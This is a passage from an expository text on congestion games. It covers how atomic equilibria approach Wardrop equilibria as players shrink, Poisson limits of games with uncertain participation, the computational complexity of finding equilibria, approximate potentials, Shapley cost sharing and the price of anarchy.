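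Smaller units bring the outcome closer to that of continuous splitting. For polymatroid games in which all costs are affine with positive slopes, Harks compares equilibria in which players send packets of a fixed size with the unique continuous equilibrium. Each player's weight on a resource differs between the two by at most a constant times the packet size. The constant depends on the numbers of players and resources, but not on the cost functions.

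## When many small players approximate a continuum

Real drivers are not infinitesimal, so Wardrop's continuum is useful only if it approximates a game with many small players. Weighted games give some reason to doubt that it does, because they may have no pure equilibrium, and in the cubic game's mixed equilibrium the expected costs are about three times those in the continuum. Cominetti and colleagues prove that these differences disappear if every player is small enough.

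### The theorem

Take a fixed set of resources whose cost functions are continuous and never fall as load rises. Players belong to a fixed list of types, and all players of one type have the same strategies. Now consider a sequence of weighted games on these resources in which

- the largest weight of any player tends to zero;
- the total weight of each type tends to a limit.

By the theorem, for any choice of one mixed equilibrium from each game, every limit point of the expected loads is a Wardrop equilibrium of the continuum with the limiting totals. Wherever the expected loads converge, the actual loads, which are random, converge in probability to the same constants.

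The theorem refers to limit points because the continuum may have several equilibria if some costs are constant, and the loads could then jump between them from one game to the next. With strictly increasing costs, the loads in every sequence of equilibria converge to the unique Wardrop loads.

The games in the sequence need not have pure equilibria. Dividing all the weights in the cubic game by the same number reduces every cost by the same factor, so the game still has no pure equilibrium. Suppose n players of weight 1/n choose between two ordinary roads, while three more players, of weights 1/n, 2/n and 1/n, play the cubic game on six separate resources. The combined game has no pure equilibrium for any n, because the cubic game has none. The theorem still applies, and the three additional players never put a total load of more than 4/n on any resource.

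Continuity matters more, because without it the limit of atomic equilibria may not be a Wardrop equilibrium. In the earlier example, one road's cost jumps from 0 to 2 when its load exceeds ½, and the other road always costs 1. If n equal players share a total load of 1, they are in equilibrium when the first road is as full as it can be without exceeding ½. As n grows, the loads approach an even split, which is not a Wardrop equilibrium.

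### Why the loads converge

The cubic game's mixed equilibrium had a higher cost than the continuum's because the loads were random and each player added its own weight to them. The proof shows that both effects vanish as the players' individual weights approach zero.

A player of weight w_i who uses a resource with probability p adds w_i²p(1 − p) to the variance of its load. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the variance is at most

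¼ Σ_i w_i² ≤ ¼ × (largest weight) × (total weight).

The second step replaces one factor w_i in each square by the largest weight. The variance therefore tends to zero as the largest weight does. The table gives the bound for players of equal weight with a total weight of 1.

| Players | Weight of each | Limit on variance of a load | Limit on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.158 |
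| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |

A load reaches these limits if every player uses the resource with probability ½, for example when each tosses a fair coin to choose between two identical roads.

A player's own effect is easier to bound because its conditional load on a resource differs from the ordinary load by at most the player's weight.

It remains to show that the limiting loads meet Wardrop's condition. Suppose a strategy carries some load in the limit. Then in every game far enough along the sequence, some player uses it with positive probability, and its expected cost to that player is no higher than that of any alternative. The loads in this comparison all approach constants, and they stay bounded because the total weight does. Since the cost functions are continuous, the expected costs approach the costs at the limiting loads, so the inequality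 also holds in the limit, as Wardrop's condition requires.

The cubic game shows how quickly the two effects can fade. If we replace each player with m equal copies that share its weight, tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium for the copies of players 1 and 2, because swapping A and B for everyone leaves the costs unchanged.

| Copies of each player | Expected unit cost, copies of player 1 | Expected unit cost, copies of player 2 |
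|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 22.74 | 22.90 |
| 10,000 | 22.38 | 22.38 |

In the continuum, the cost is 22.375. If m is even, the game also has a pure equilibrium in which half the copies of each player use A and half use B. Its loads and costs exactly equal those of the continuum, even with only two copies of each player.

The proof does not use a potential, which most weighted games lack. Sandholm had shown in 2001 that potential games with infinitely many players arise as limits of finite ones, but that work addressed the convergence of the potentials, not that of the equilibria.

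### Earlier results for splittable and equal players

Haurie and Marcotte proved the first convergence theorem of this kind in 1985, for players who can split their weight. They replaced each player with n smaller copies and showed that the equilibria approach a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows. Splittable players do not randomise in these equilibria, so convergence requires only that each player's effect on its own costs vanish.

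In the two-road example from the previous section, with costs 10 + x and 1 + 10x and a total load of 1, two equal players put a load of 0.36 on the first road. That load falls to 0.165 with ten players and 0.099 with a hundred, close to the continuum's 0.091.

According to *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018), Wan extended this theorem to games in which splittable players share the roads with a continuum, and allowed the smaller players who replace them to differ in size. Jacquot and Wan study parallel roads on which each member of the continuum may have its own constraints and preferences. They approximate this population by a finite number of splittable players and give explicit bounds on the error. They use the finite game to compute the Wardrop equilibrium because, with so much variety among the players, the continuum's equilibrium conditions involve infinitely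 many unknowns. The finite game need not have a unique equilibrium, since any sequence of its equilibria leads to the same limit.

For unsplittable players, the closest forerunner is Milchtaich's 2000 work on large crowding games. These are singleton games with equal weights, where different types of player may have different costs for the same resource. Milchtaich had proved in 1996 that they always have pure equilibria. If each player is replaced by m copies and the total weight stays fixed, the pure equilibria converge to the unique equilibrium of the continuum as m grows, except for some special choices of the cost functions. The later theorem of Cominetti and colleagues adds unequal weights, strategies with several resources and mixed equilibria, but it does not fully contain Milchtaich's result because it assumes that all users of a resource face the same cost function.

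### The Wheatstone network

Cominetti and colleagues illustrate their theorem on the Wheatstone network, which has two routes and a road connecting them. The upper route starts with a road whose cost equals its load and ends with a road that always costs 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The connecting road is free and lets players take both variable-cost roads. Suppose n equal players with a total weight of 1 travel through this network.

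A player on the upper route can replace its last road, which costs 1, with the crossing road and the lower route's variable road. The variable road costs at most 1 even if everyone uses it, so the switch never raises the player's cost. It lowers the expected cost unless every other player is certain to use that variable road. In equilibrium, therefore, at most one player can ever use the upper route, and by the same argument at most one can ever use the lower route.

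With two players, one may take the upper route and the other the lower, at a cost of 1.5 each. With more players, almost everyone must take the crossing route. (For three or more players, Cominetti and colleagues list only equilibria in which at most one player leaves the crossing route, but there is also an equilibrium in which one player takes the upper route and another the lower.) With n players, the load on each variable road is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for 10 players, 0.99 for 100 and 0.9999 for 10,000. In the continuum, everyone takes the crossing route at a cost of 2.

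The loads here converge faster than the general variance bound guarantees, because at most two players randomise. The standard deviation of a load is therefore at most 1/(2n), compared with 1/(2√n) in the coin-tossing example.

### How close a finite game is

Convergence alone does not tell an engineer whether a thousand vehicles are enough. To bound the error, Cominetti and colleagues assume that the slope of every cost function lies between two positive numbers, s_min and s_max, at all loads up to the total weight d. They also assume that the slope changes by at most K per unit of load. Let k be the largest number of resources in any strategy and w the largest weight. The root-mean-square difference between a resource's load in a mixed equilibrium and its Wardrop load is then at most θ√w, where

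θ = √(d/4) + √(k d (2s_max + K d/4) / s_min).

The first term comes from the variance bound. The second limits the distance between the expected loads x_e and the Wardrop loads, written x̂_e. At the expected loads, a strategy in use may cost slightly more than an alternative, because of the players' own weights and the randomness of the loads. The excess is at most

ε = k (2s_max + K d/4) w.

The distance then follows from

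s_min Σ_e (x_e − x̂_e)² ≤ Σ_e [c_e(x_e) − c_e(x̂_e)](x_e − x̂_e) ≤ ε d.

The first inequality holds because every cost rises at a rate of at least s_min. The second follows from bounding the parts of the sum for each set of costs separately. At the Wardrop costs, the loads x_e have at least as high a total cost as the loads x̂_e, so that part cannot increase the sum. At the costs produced by x_e, changing to the Wardrop loads lowers the total cost by at most ε per unit of traffic. Dividing by s_min and taking the square root gives the second term of θ√w.

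For two roads whose costs equal their loads and a total weight of 1, θ is ½ + √2, or about 1.91. The error is therefore at most 0.61 with 10 equal players, 0.19 with 100 and 0.019 with 10,000. If all the players toss fair coins, the actual errors are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.005, so the bound is nearly four times the actual error. The bound is proportional to the square root of the players' size, so halving it requires players a quarter of the size. If the total weights differ from those of the continuum, the bound has an additional term proportional to the square root of the difference.

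The requirement of a positive minimum slope excludes the Wheatstone network, where some roads have constant costs. The loads converge there anyway, but in other networks nearly flat costs can cause large errors. Cominetti and colleagues show this with two populations that start in different places and can share a central road to the same destination. The central road's cost equals its load. Each population has its own access road to the central road and its own direct road to the destination, and the cost of each of these four roads is β times its load.

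Suppose β is 0.01 and every player has weight 1, with 2,650 players in the first population and 2,703 in the second. In one pure equilibrium, 25 players from the first population and 1 from the second take the central road. In the continuum, the corresponding loads are 0 and 26.5. The total load on the central road is almost the same in both cases because the road's cost is sensitive to load. But how that load is split between the populations has little effect on anyone's cost, so one unit of indivisible weight is enough to support a very different split.

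The loads on the access roads are wrong by about 25 times the weight of one player. With β = 0.1 and populations of 46 and 53, a similar equilibrium has errors of 2.5 and 3. As β falls, the error grows roughly in proportion to w/β, and the bound grows faster. Cominetti and colleagues do not know of a game that attains the bound.

### A player who keeps a fixed share

The theorem requires the largest weight to vanish, and increasing the number of players does not guarantee this. Suppose one unsplittable player has weight 0.6 and n small players share the remaining 0.4. They choose between two roads, each with a travel time equal to its load. The only pure equilibrium, apart from swapping the roads, has the large player on one road and all the small players on the other, so the loads are 0.6 and 0.4 for every n. If all the weight belonged to a continuum of players, each road would carry 0.5.

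The variance need not vanish either. If n is even, another equilibrium has half the small players on each road while the large player tosses a fair coin. The load on each road is then 0.8 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.6²/4 = 0.09, all of it from the large player. The large player's expected unit cost is 0.8 on either road, well above the continuum's 0.5.

As total traffic grows without limit, how well the players approximate a continuum depends on the largest player's share of the traffic. Wu and colleagues give an example with two players who each have half the traffic and two roads with travel times x and 2x at load x. The players are in equilibrium if they take different roads. They are also in equilibrium if both take the first, because a player who switched to the second would have the same travel time. So the first road carries either half or all of the traffic in equilibrium, however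 much there is, whereas in a continuum it would carry two thirds.

Cominetti and colleagues leave open the case where a company, such as a navigation service or delivery firm, controls a fixed share of the traffic through many small vehicles. They conjecture that as the remaining players shrink, the limit is a composite game, in which large players who can split their traffic share the resources with a continuum of small players.

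The equilibrium of a composite game can differ substantially from Wardrop's. Suppose that, on the two roads with costs 10 + x and 1 + 10x, one splittable player controls half of the total load of 1 and a continuum controls the other half. The large player equalizes its marginal costs by putting about 0.27 on the first road and 0.23 on the second. The whole continuum takes the second road, where the unit cost is about 8.3, compared with 10.3 on the first. The first road carries three times the 0.09 it would carry if every driver were small.

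### Players who may be absent

A driver who is unlikely to appear adds little to expected traffic but can still have a significant effect when present. Over a ten-minute interval, a road may have thousands of such potential users. Cominetti and colleagues model this with players of weight 1 who take part independently, each with its own probability. Players choose strategies before knowing who will be present, and an absent player has no cost. Unlike weighted games in general, these games always have a potential and a pure equilibrium.

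Suppose the number of potential players grows, the largest probability of taking part tends to zero and the expected number of participants of each type converges. The expected loads again approach those of a Wardrop equilibrium, but the actual loads remain random. To see why, let n players each choose between two roads by tossing a fair coin, with an expected total load of d. If every player is present and has weight d/n, the variance of each road's load is d²/(4n), which tends to zero. If every player has weight 1 and is present with probability d/n, the variance is

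(d/2)(1 − d/(2n)),

which tends to d/2.

In the limit, each load has a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of many independent events that are each unlikely. A Poisson load with mean x equals k with probability e^(−x) x^k/k!, and its variance is also x. If d is 1 in the two-road example, each road is empty about 61% of the time, has one user 30% of the time and two or more 9% of the time.

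The means come from a continuum game with different cost functions. A player who is present always meets a load of at least 1 on the resource it uses, so the cost at mean load x becomes

č(x) = E[c(1 + X)],

where X is a Poisson variable with mean x. A road with cost x has the new cost 1 + x, and a road with cost x² has the new cost 1 + 3x + x². The original costs matter only at whole numbers of users, and averaging smooths out any jumps between them. For example, if a road is free for a single user and costs 1 for two or more, its new cost is 1 − e^(−x). The theorem requires that costs do not grow too fast. All polynomials and exponentials qualify, but a cost of k! for k users does not.

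On the Wheatstone network, the changed cost functions lead players to avoid the crossing route, which everyone took when weights vanished. Suppose the expected number of participants is 1. Each variable road now costs 1 + x, while the constant-cost roads still cost 1. The crossing route replaces a road that costs 1 with one that costs more than 1 whenever anyone else might use it. In the limit, half the expected traffic therefore takes the upper route and half the lower, and a player who is present has an expected cost of 2.5. The outcome differs from the vanishing-weight case because each participant here adds a full unit of load, although the expected traffic and original cost functions are the same.

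Cominetti and colleagues also bound the error for this limit, measured by the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of loads. The bound is the largest probability of taking part plus a term that shrinks roughly like the square root of that probability. It requires the new cost functions to have slopes bounded away from zero, which holds if a second user raises the cost of every resource.

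The limiting game is a Poisson game, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1998 to study situations such as large elections, where nobody knows exactly how many people will take part. In these games, a player has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outsider has about the total number. Myerson derived Poisson games from general principles. Cominetti and colleagues show that they also arise as limits of finite games, and that this holds beyond congestion games if costs are bounded.

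Traffic data give some support for the Poisson limit. Cominetti and colleagues plot the number of vehicles on a road in Dublin in three ten-minute periods on Thursday mornings over two years. The counts varied from week to week roughly according to a Poisson distribution, whereas a Wardrop equilibrium gives only a single number for each road. But the comparison tests the randomness of the counts, not the drivers' choice of routes, because vehicles arriving independently on a road with no alternative would produce a similar pattern.

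The Poisson theorem covers only players of equal weight. A model of a road used by both cars and lorries would need players who differ in weight as well as in their probability of appearing. Cominetti and colleagues expect the loads in such a model to approach weighted sums of Poisson variables, but they have not proved this.

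## Computing equilibria and replacing the potential function

A continuum of players approximates a game with many small players and is much easier to solve. We can find a Wardrop equilibrium by minimising Beckmann's integral. If costs never fall as load rises, the integral is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck above the minimum. As Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) note in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, some methods for minimising convex functions take a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of digits of accuracy. A road network can have far more routes than roads, but the algorithm only needs to track how much traffic each population puts on each road.

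A problem is usually considered easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. By this standard, finding an equilibrium is hard in most finite congestion games, even when one is certain to exist.

### Finding a pure equilibrium that must exist

Players in a unit-weight game always reach a pure equilibrium if they keep making improving moves one at a time. However, 50 players with two strategies each have about 10¹⁵ profiles, and the moves may pass through a great many of them. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that in some games, reaching equilibrium from almost every starting profile takes an exponentially long sequence of improving moves.

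Other algorithms probably cannot avoid the difficulty. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a unit-weight game is PLS-complete. In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, the goal is to find a solution with no better neighbour, and a computer can quickly check whether a given solution has a better neighbour. A problem in PLS is complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Ackermann and colleagues later showed that finding a pure equilibrium remains PLS-complete when all costs are linear.

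Fabrikant and coauthors also found that an equilibrium is easy to compute when all players travel between the same two places in a network and costs never fall as load rises. Their method replaces each road with n parallel lanes, where n is the number of players. Each lane holds one player, and the lanes have costs c(1), c(2), …, c(n). A minimum-cost flow of n players fills the lowest-cost lanes of each road first, so its total cost equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard algorithms find such a flow in polynomial time without splitting any player. The flow gives a global minimum of the potential, although an equilibrium requires only a local minimum.

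### Deciding whether a weighted game has one

When players have unequal weights, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be hard. Dunkel and Schulz (2008) proved in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* that this problem is strongly NP-hard for weighted network games. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", such as a proposed equilibrium. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "strongly" means that the difficulty does not depend on very large numbers in the input. The result still holds for a fixed number of players who cannot split their flow.

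Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020), in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, show how this hardness arises with polynomial costs by building a congestion game that imitates a Boolean circuit, which turns a list of input bits into one output bit. Deciding whether some input makes the output 1 is a standard NP-hard problem. Circuits can consist entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise.

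Each gate has a player who chooses between two resources, labelled 0 and 1. Each of the two players who supply the gate's inputs also uses one of these resources, depending on that player's own bit. If costs are quadratic, resource 1 costs x² and resource 0 costs 3x², up to a common scale.

| Players who supply the inputs | Gate player's cost on 0 | Gate player's cost on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both on 1 | 3 | 9 |
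| one on each | 12 | 4 |
| both on 0 | 27 | 1 |

The gate player therefore chooses the correct output, and the wrong one would cost it at least three times as much. The player's choice also affects its cost at the gates it feeds, but costs shrink by a large factor from each gate to the next, so the cost at its own gate matters most. A separate arrangement ensures that the players representing the input bits never gain by switching. Each input then gives exactly one pure equilibrium, in which the gate players compute the circuit's output.

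The last step attaches a small weighted game that has no pure equilibrium and gives each of its players an outside option with a fixed cost. If the circuit's output is 1, the output player uses every resource of the attached game, which raises costs there enough that all its players take the outside option. If the output is 0, the attached game's strategies cost less than the outside option, so its players return to them and never reach a pure equilibrium. The combined game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the output 1.

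The circuit part needs only players of equal weight, so it also has consequences for unit-weight games. Christodoulou and colleagues show that, even with linear costs, it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has a pure equilibrium in which a particular player's cost stays below a given limit.

### Computing mixed equilibria

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so the only possible difficulty is finding one. For games in general, this problem is complete for the class PPAD, which captures the search for fixed points of continuous functions, such as the one in Nash's proof.

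In a unit-weight game, an algorithm can also search for a mixed equilibrium by lowering the expected value of Rosenthal's potential. When a player changes its probabilities, the expected potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected cost. A mixed equilibrium is therefore a point where no player can lower the expected potential by changing its own probabilities. This places the problem in PLS as well as PPAD. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that the problems in both classes are exactly those in CLS (continuous local search).

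Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a unit-weight game is CLS-complete. This is no harder than finding a pure equilibrium, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, but it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm either. Hubáček and Yogev had already shown that some problems in CLS are hard under certain cryptographic assumptions.

Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof uses interactions among groups of five players, and its strategies need not be routes through a network. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (September 2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan extended the result to networks of one-way roads where each road's cost is a constant times its number of users.

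The proof starts from a CLS-complete problem about quadratic functions, which may contain squares such as x². An expected potential cannot contain squares because it is linear in each player's own probabilities. The proof therefore represents x by two players with probabilities x and y, and replaces x² with xy. This works if the two probabilities agree in equilibrium, but they may not, so the proof adds control players. If any control player randomises, one pair-by-pair copy of the original problem has matching probabilities and gives the solution directly. If none does, their pure choices solve a discrete search problem that encodes the same solution.

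Both completeness results are for players of equal weight, but the hardness also holds for weighted games, which include equal-weight games as a special case. Weighted games with affine costs have an exact potential, so the downhill argument still applies. With other costs there may be no potential, and finding a mixed equilibrium can be as hard as it is in general two-player games.

The construction that represented matching pennies as a weighted game extends to show this. Suppose player 1's cost is a_ij and player 2's is b_ij when they choose strategies i and j. Adding constants to the players' costs does not change the equilibria, so we can assume that a_ij ≥ b_ij ≥ 0. Give the players weights 1 and 2, and create a resource for every pair (i, j). Player 1 uses it when choosing i and player 2 uses it when choosing j, so they share it only when they choose exactly that pair. Its unit cost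 is

- 0 at load 1;
- a_ij − b_ij at load 2;
- a_ij at load 3.

Player 1's total cost is then a_ij. Player 2's is b_ij plus an amount that depends only on j, and adding a private resource for each j can make that amount the same for all of player 2's strategies. The weighted game therefore has the same equilibria as the original, and it has only a few more resources than the original has pairs of strategies. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, so it is also PPAD-complete for two-player weighted games with nondecreasing costs. The construction chooses the cost at each load separately, so it does not prove PPAD-completeness for low-degree polynomial costs.

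### Letting the players cycle

When a game has no pure equilibrium, one alternative is the sink equilibrium, a set of profiles among which best responses circulate. It requires neither a potential function nor randomised strategies.

In the six-road network with players of weight 1 and 2, the sink equilibrium has four profiles, and exactly one player wants to change its route in each. If a coin toss decides each day which player may reconsider its route, the players spend a quarter of their days in each profile on average. Their average unit costs are then about 30.8 for the light player and 39.4 for the heavy one.

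The same game has a mixed equilibrium in which the light player takes the crossing route with probability 0.8 and the direct road otherwise, while the heavy player goes via U with probability 0.125 and via V otherwise. Their expected unit costs are then 31 and 41, so both do better on average by cycling.

These averages depend on how often each player gets a turn. If the heavy player gets nine turns out of ten, the players spend 90% of their days in the two profiles where the light player wants to move. A sink equilibrium may also contain an enormous number of profiles, which can make it both vague as a prediction and difficult to compute.

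### How an approximate potential works

Another substitute is an α-approximate equilibrium, a single profile in which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of α by moving. The cubic game has no pure equilibrium, but each profile in which players 1 and 2 choose the same letter is a 1.0125-approximate equilibrium. In these profiles, player 2 can only lower its cost from 81 to 80, and player 1 cannot lower its cost at all.

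A function can guarantee such a profile without matching cost changes exactly. Suppose Φ is a sum over resources, and that whenever a player joins a resource, its total cost there is at least the rise in Φ and at most α times that rise. When a player switches strategies, joining new resources raises Φ by at most the player's new cost on them, and leaving old ones lowers Φ by at least 1/α of its old cost on them. So Φ falls whenever the switch cuts the player's cost by more than a factor of α. The argument still holds when the two strategies share resources, because subtracting the shared cost from both the old and new costs only makes the proportional saving larger.

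A profile that minimises Φ is thus an α-approximate equilibrium. Players also reach one if they move only when doing so cuts their costs by more than a factor of α, since such moves cannot cycle. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos and Poças, 2022) gives a general form of this method that also covers costs that fall as load rises.

For quadratic costs, a function from Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*, gives a simple derivation. If resource e costs a_e x² per unit of weight, let

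Φ(s) = Σ_e a_e [L_e³/3 + (2/3) Σ_{i on e} w_i³].

The first term is the continuum's integral. The second corrects for the size of the players, so that a player joining an empty resource raises Φ by exactly its total cost. If a player of weight w joins a resource that already has load L, then, leaving out the factor a_e, Φ rises by

[(L + w)³ − L³]/3 + (2/3)w³ = w(L² + Lw + w²),

while the player's total cost there is

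w(L + w)² = w(L² + 2Lw + w²).

The cost is therefore larger than the rise by a factor of

1 + Lw/(L² + Lw + w²).

Since L² + w² is at least 2Lw, the fraction is at most 1/3, with equality when L = w. Every weighted game with these costs therefore has a 4/3-approximate equilibrium. For players of weight 1 and 2 on a road with cost x², Φ is 15 in either order of arrival. If the heavy player arrives second, Φ rises by 14 and that player's cost is 18, about 1.29 times the rise.

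The same method works for a cost of x^d, with

L^(d+1)/(d + 1) + [d/(d + 1)] Σ w_i^(d+1)

as the resource's part of Φ. Expanding the player's cost in powers of L and w gives terms proportional to L^t w^(d+1−t). The rise in Φ contains the same terms, but divides each one with t ≥ 1 by d + 1 − t. This divisor is never more than d, so the cost is at most d times the rise. A polynomial with several terms behaves like several resources that players always use together, so the result covers all polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients.

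### How close to equilibrium a game must come

Caragiannis and colleagues obtained the first such result, with a factor of d! for degree d. Later work lowered the factor to d + 1 and then to d. For low degrees, a more careful calculation than the one above gives smaller factors, which Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik had already obtained with a different potential.

| Highest power in the costs | An approximate equilibrium always exists with factor | Some games have none below factor |
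|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 1.785 | 1.107 |
| 4 | 2.326 | 1.153 |

The last column comes from games with two players and four roads, arranged as in the earlier example with square-root and linear costs. In one such game, two roads cost x, two cost 0.58x², and the players have weights 1 and 0.3. The players always share exactly one road, and either player can change which kind of road they share.

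| Road that the players share | Unit cost of the player of weight 1 | Unit cost of the player of weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| cost x | 1.880 | 1.352 |
| cost 0.58x² | 1.980 | 1.280 |

The heavy player prefers to share a road with cost x, and the light player prefers to share one with cost 0.58x². In every profile, one of them can cut its cost by a factor of more than 1.05.

For large d, Christodoulou and colleagues construct games with no approximate equilibrium below a factor of √d/(2 ln d), which leaves a wide gap between that bound and d. They also attach such a game to their circuit. For every factor ruled out this way, they show that deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

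These games need more players as d grows, because a game with n players always has an n-approximate equilibrium, whatever its nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions. The proof uses the sum of the players' unit costs. When a player moves, another player's cost can rise only on resources that the mover has just joined, and the mover has the same unit cost there, so each of the other n − 1 players' costs rises by at most the mover's new cost. The sum changes by at most n times the mover's new cost minus its old cost, so it falls whenever the mover cuts its cost by more than a factor of n. This guarantee is nearly the best possible for costs that jump at a certain load, since some games with such costs have no approximate equilibrium below a factor of roughly n/ln n.

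The guarantee for polynomial costs improves when each player is small compared with the traffic around it. Suppose that, whenever a player uses a resource with cost x^k, the other users' total weight is at least τk times the player's own. Caragiannis and Fanelli show that the factor is then at most e^(1/τ). For fourth-power costs, this bound is about 1.11 if the others always have at least 40 times the player's weight, and about 1.01 if they have at least 400 times. This agrees with the convergence results for vanishing weights, but gives a pure profile in the finite game instead of a mixed equilibrium.

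Giannakopoulos and Poças prove that a 3/2-approximate equilibrium always exists if costs are nondecreasing and concave (rising less and less steeply). For fixed charges that players share in proportion to weight, they prove existence with an approximation factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights.

### Finding an approximate equilibrium quickly

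An approximate potential guarantees that a suitable profile exists and that certain moves lead to it, but the number of moves may still be exponential unless every move lowers the potential by a large enough fraction. If that fraction is always at least 1/p, the potential after k moves is at most (1 − 1/p)^k times its starting value. The players then stop after at most about p times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the potential's starting value to its minimum. Even if this ratio is very large, its logarithm is only proportional to its number of digits.

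The difficulty comes from players with very different costs. A player whose cost is a billionth of the total may halve its cost and hardly change the potential. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore divide the process into phases in which only players with comparable costs move. The rules for these moves ensure that later phases barely disturb what earlier ones achieved. For degrees above 1, the algorithm works on the modified game that replaces x² with a different quadratic expression in the players' weights. This game has an exact potential, and the algorithm then transfers the result to the original game.

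This was the first polynomial-time algorithm of its kind for weighted games, but its factors are much larger than those in the existence results. For linear costs, where an exact equilibrium always exists, the algorithm guarantees a factor only slightly above (3 + √5)/2 (about 2.62). For polynomials of a fixed degree d ≥ 2, the factor is d^(2d+o(d)), where o(d) is a term that becomes negligible relative to d. As Ren and colleagues recount, Feldotto and coauthors lowered this to d^(d+o(d)) with a randomised algorithm, and Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz then achieved the same factor without randomisation.

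Ren and colleagues obtain much smaller factors in polynomial time under additional restrictions. If every weight lies between 1 and W, their second algorithm comes as close as desired to a factor of

2W(d + 1)/(2W + d + 1).

For quadratic costs, this is about 1.71 if W = 2 and 2.61 if W = 10. The algorithm lets players make best responses that reduce their costs by enough. The bound on its number of steps grows in proportion to W^(d+1) and to the largest ratio between any two positive coefficients in the cost functions. A game with coefficients of 1 and a trillion takes few digits to write down, but its bound is a trillion times larger than if the coefficients were equal. The earlier algorithms do not have this limitation.

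A polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria is unlikely to exist for arbitrary cost functions. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that, even with equal weights, the problem is PLS-complete for any polynomial-time computable approximation factor. Caragiannis and colleagues report the same for linear costs with negative constants, which is why the results for polynomial costs require nonnegative coefficients.

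### Charging Shapley shares

One can change how players share the joint cost instead of accepting approximate equilibria. Kollias and Roughgarden restore an exact potential by using Shapley shares, which average what each player adds to the joint cost over all orders of arrival.

The six-road network illustrates the effect on equilibrium. Its only quadratic road is the one from the origin to U, which costs (9/8)x². The other roads have affine costs, for which Shapley and proportional shares are the same. When the players meet on the quadratic road, proportional sharing charges the light player 10.125 and the heavy player 20.25. Shapley shares are 11.25 and 19.125, so the heavy player's cost there is 9.5625 per unit of weight. The four profiles that formed a cycle now have the following costs:

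| Light player | Heavy player | Light player's unit cost | Heavy player's unit cost | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossing | via U | 31.25 | 41.56 | light player switches to the direct road and pays 31 |
| crossing | via V | 31.125 | 42 | either player can gain |
| direct | via V | 31 | 37 | heavy player switches to U and pays 36.5 |
| direct | via U | 31 | 36.5 | none |

The last profile is a pure equilibrium. The light player stays on the direct road because the crossing route now costs 31.25 instead of 30.125.

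Using Shapley shares changes the game. If costs are travel times, both players spend the same time per unit of weight on a road they share, regardless of the accounting rule. To apply Shapley shares, a road authority would have to collect the equivalent of 1.125 from the light player and pay it to the heavy one whenever both used the quadratic road. The method is more practical where an operator already decides how to bill its users.

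When a resource has a fixed charge, the joint cost is the same whoever uses it, so ordinary Shapley shares would be equal for all users, whatever their weights. Kollias and Roughgarden therefore use another version of the Shapley value. They put the users in a random order, and the first player pays the whole charge. They fill the order from the end, choosing each remaining player with probability proportional to 1 divided by its weight, so heavier players are more likely to come first. Each player's share of the charge is its probability of coming first.

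With weights 1 and 2, the light player comes last with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the light player's share is 1/3 and the heavy player's is 2/3, as under proportional sharing. If another player of weight 1 joins, the shares become 7/30, 7/30 and 16/30, whereas proportional sharing would give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These games always have a pure equilibrium because they have a weighted potential. Proportional sharing guarantees one only when there are two players.

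Shapley shares do not make equilibria easier to find in general. If all players have the same weight, everyone using a resource is assigned the same share, so the game is a Rosenthal congestion game and finding a pure equilibrium is still PLS-complete.

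## The cost of selfish choice under each model

Players who reach an equilibrium may still spend more in total than they would if a planner assigned their strategies. The price of anarchy measures this loss. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the least possible total cost, where the total cost adds up every player's weight times its unit cost:

C = Σ_e L_e c_e(L_e).

The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. If all costs are affine with nonnegative coefficients, the price of anarchy can be as high as the following figures:

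| Players | Highest price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| a continuum | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| atomic and unsplittable, equal weights | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| atomic and unsplittable, any weights | (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618 |

With affine costs, the price of anarchy is at most 3/2 for atomic players who can split their weight. Unequal weights can affect whether a pure equilibrium exists, but with affine costs they raise the worst-case ratio by less than 5%. Most of the increase over the non-atomic model already occurs when players have equal weights that they cannot split.

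### Pigou's two roads

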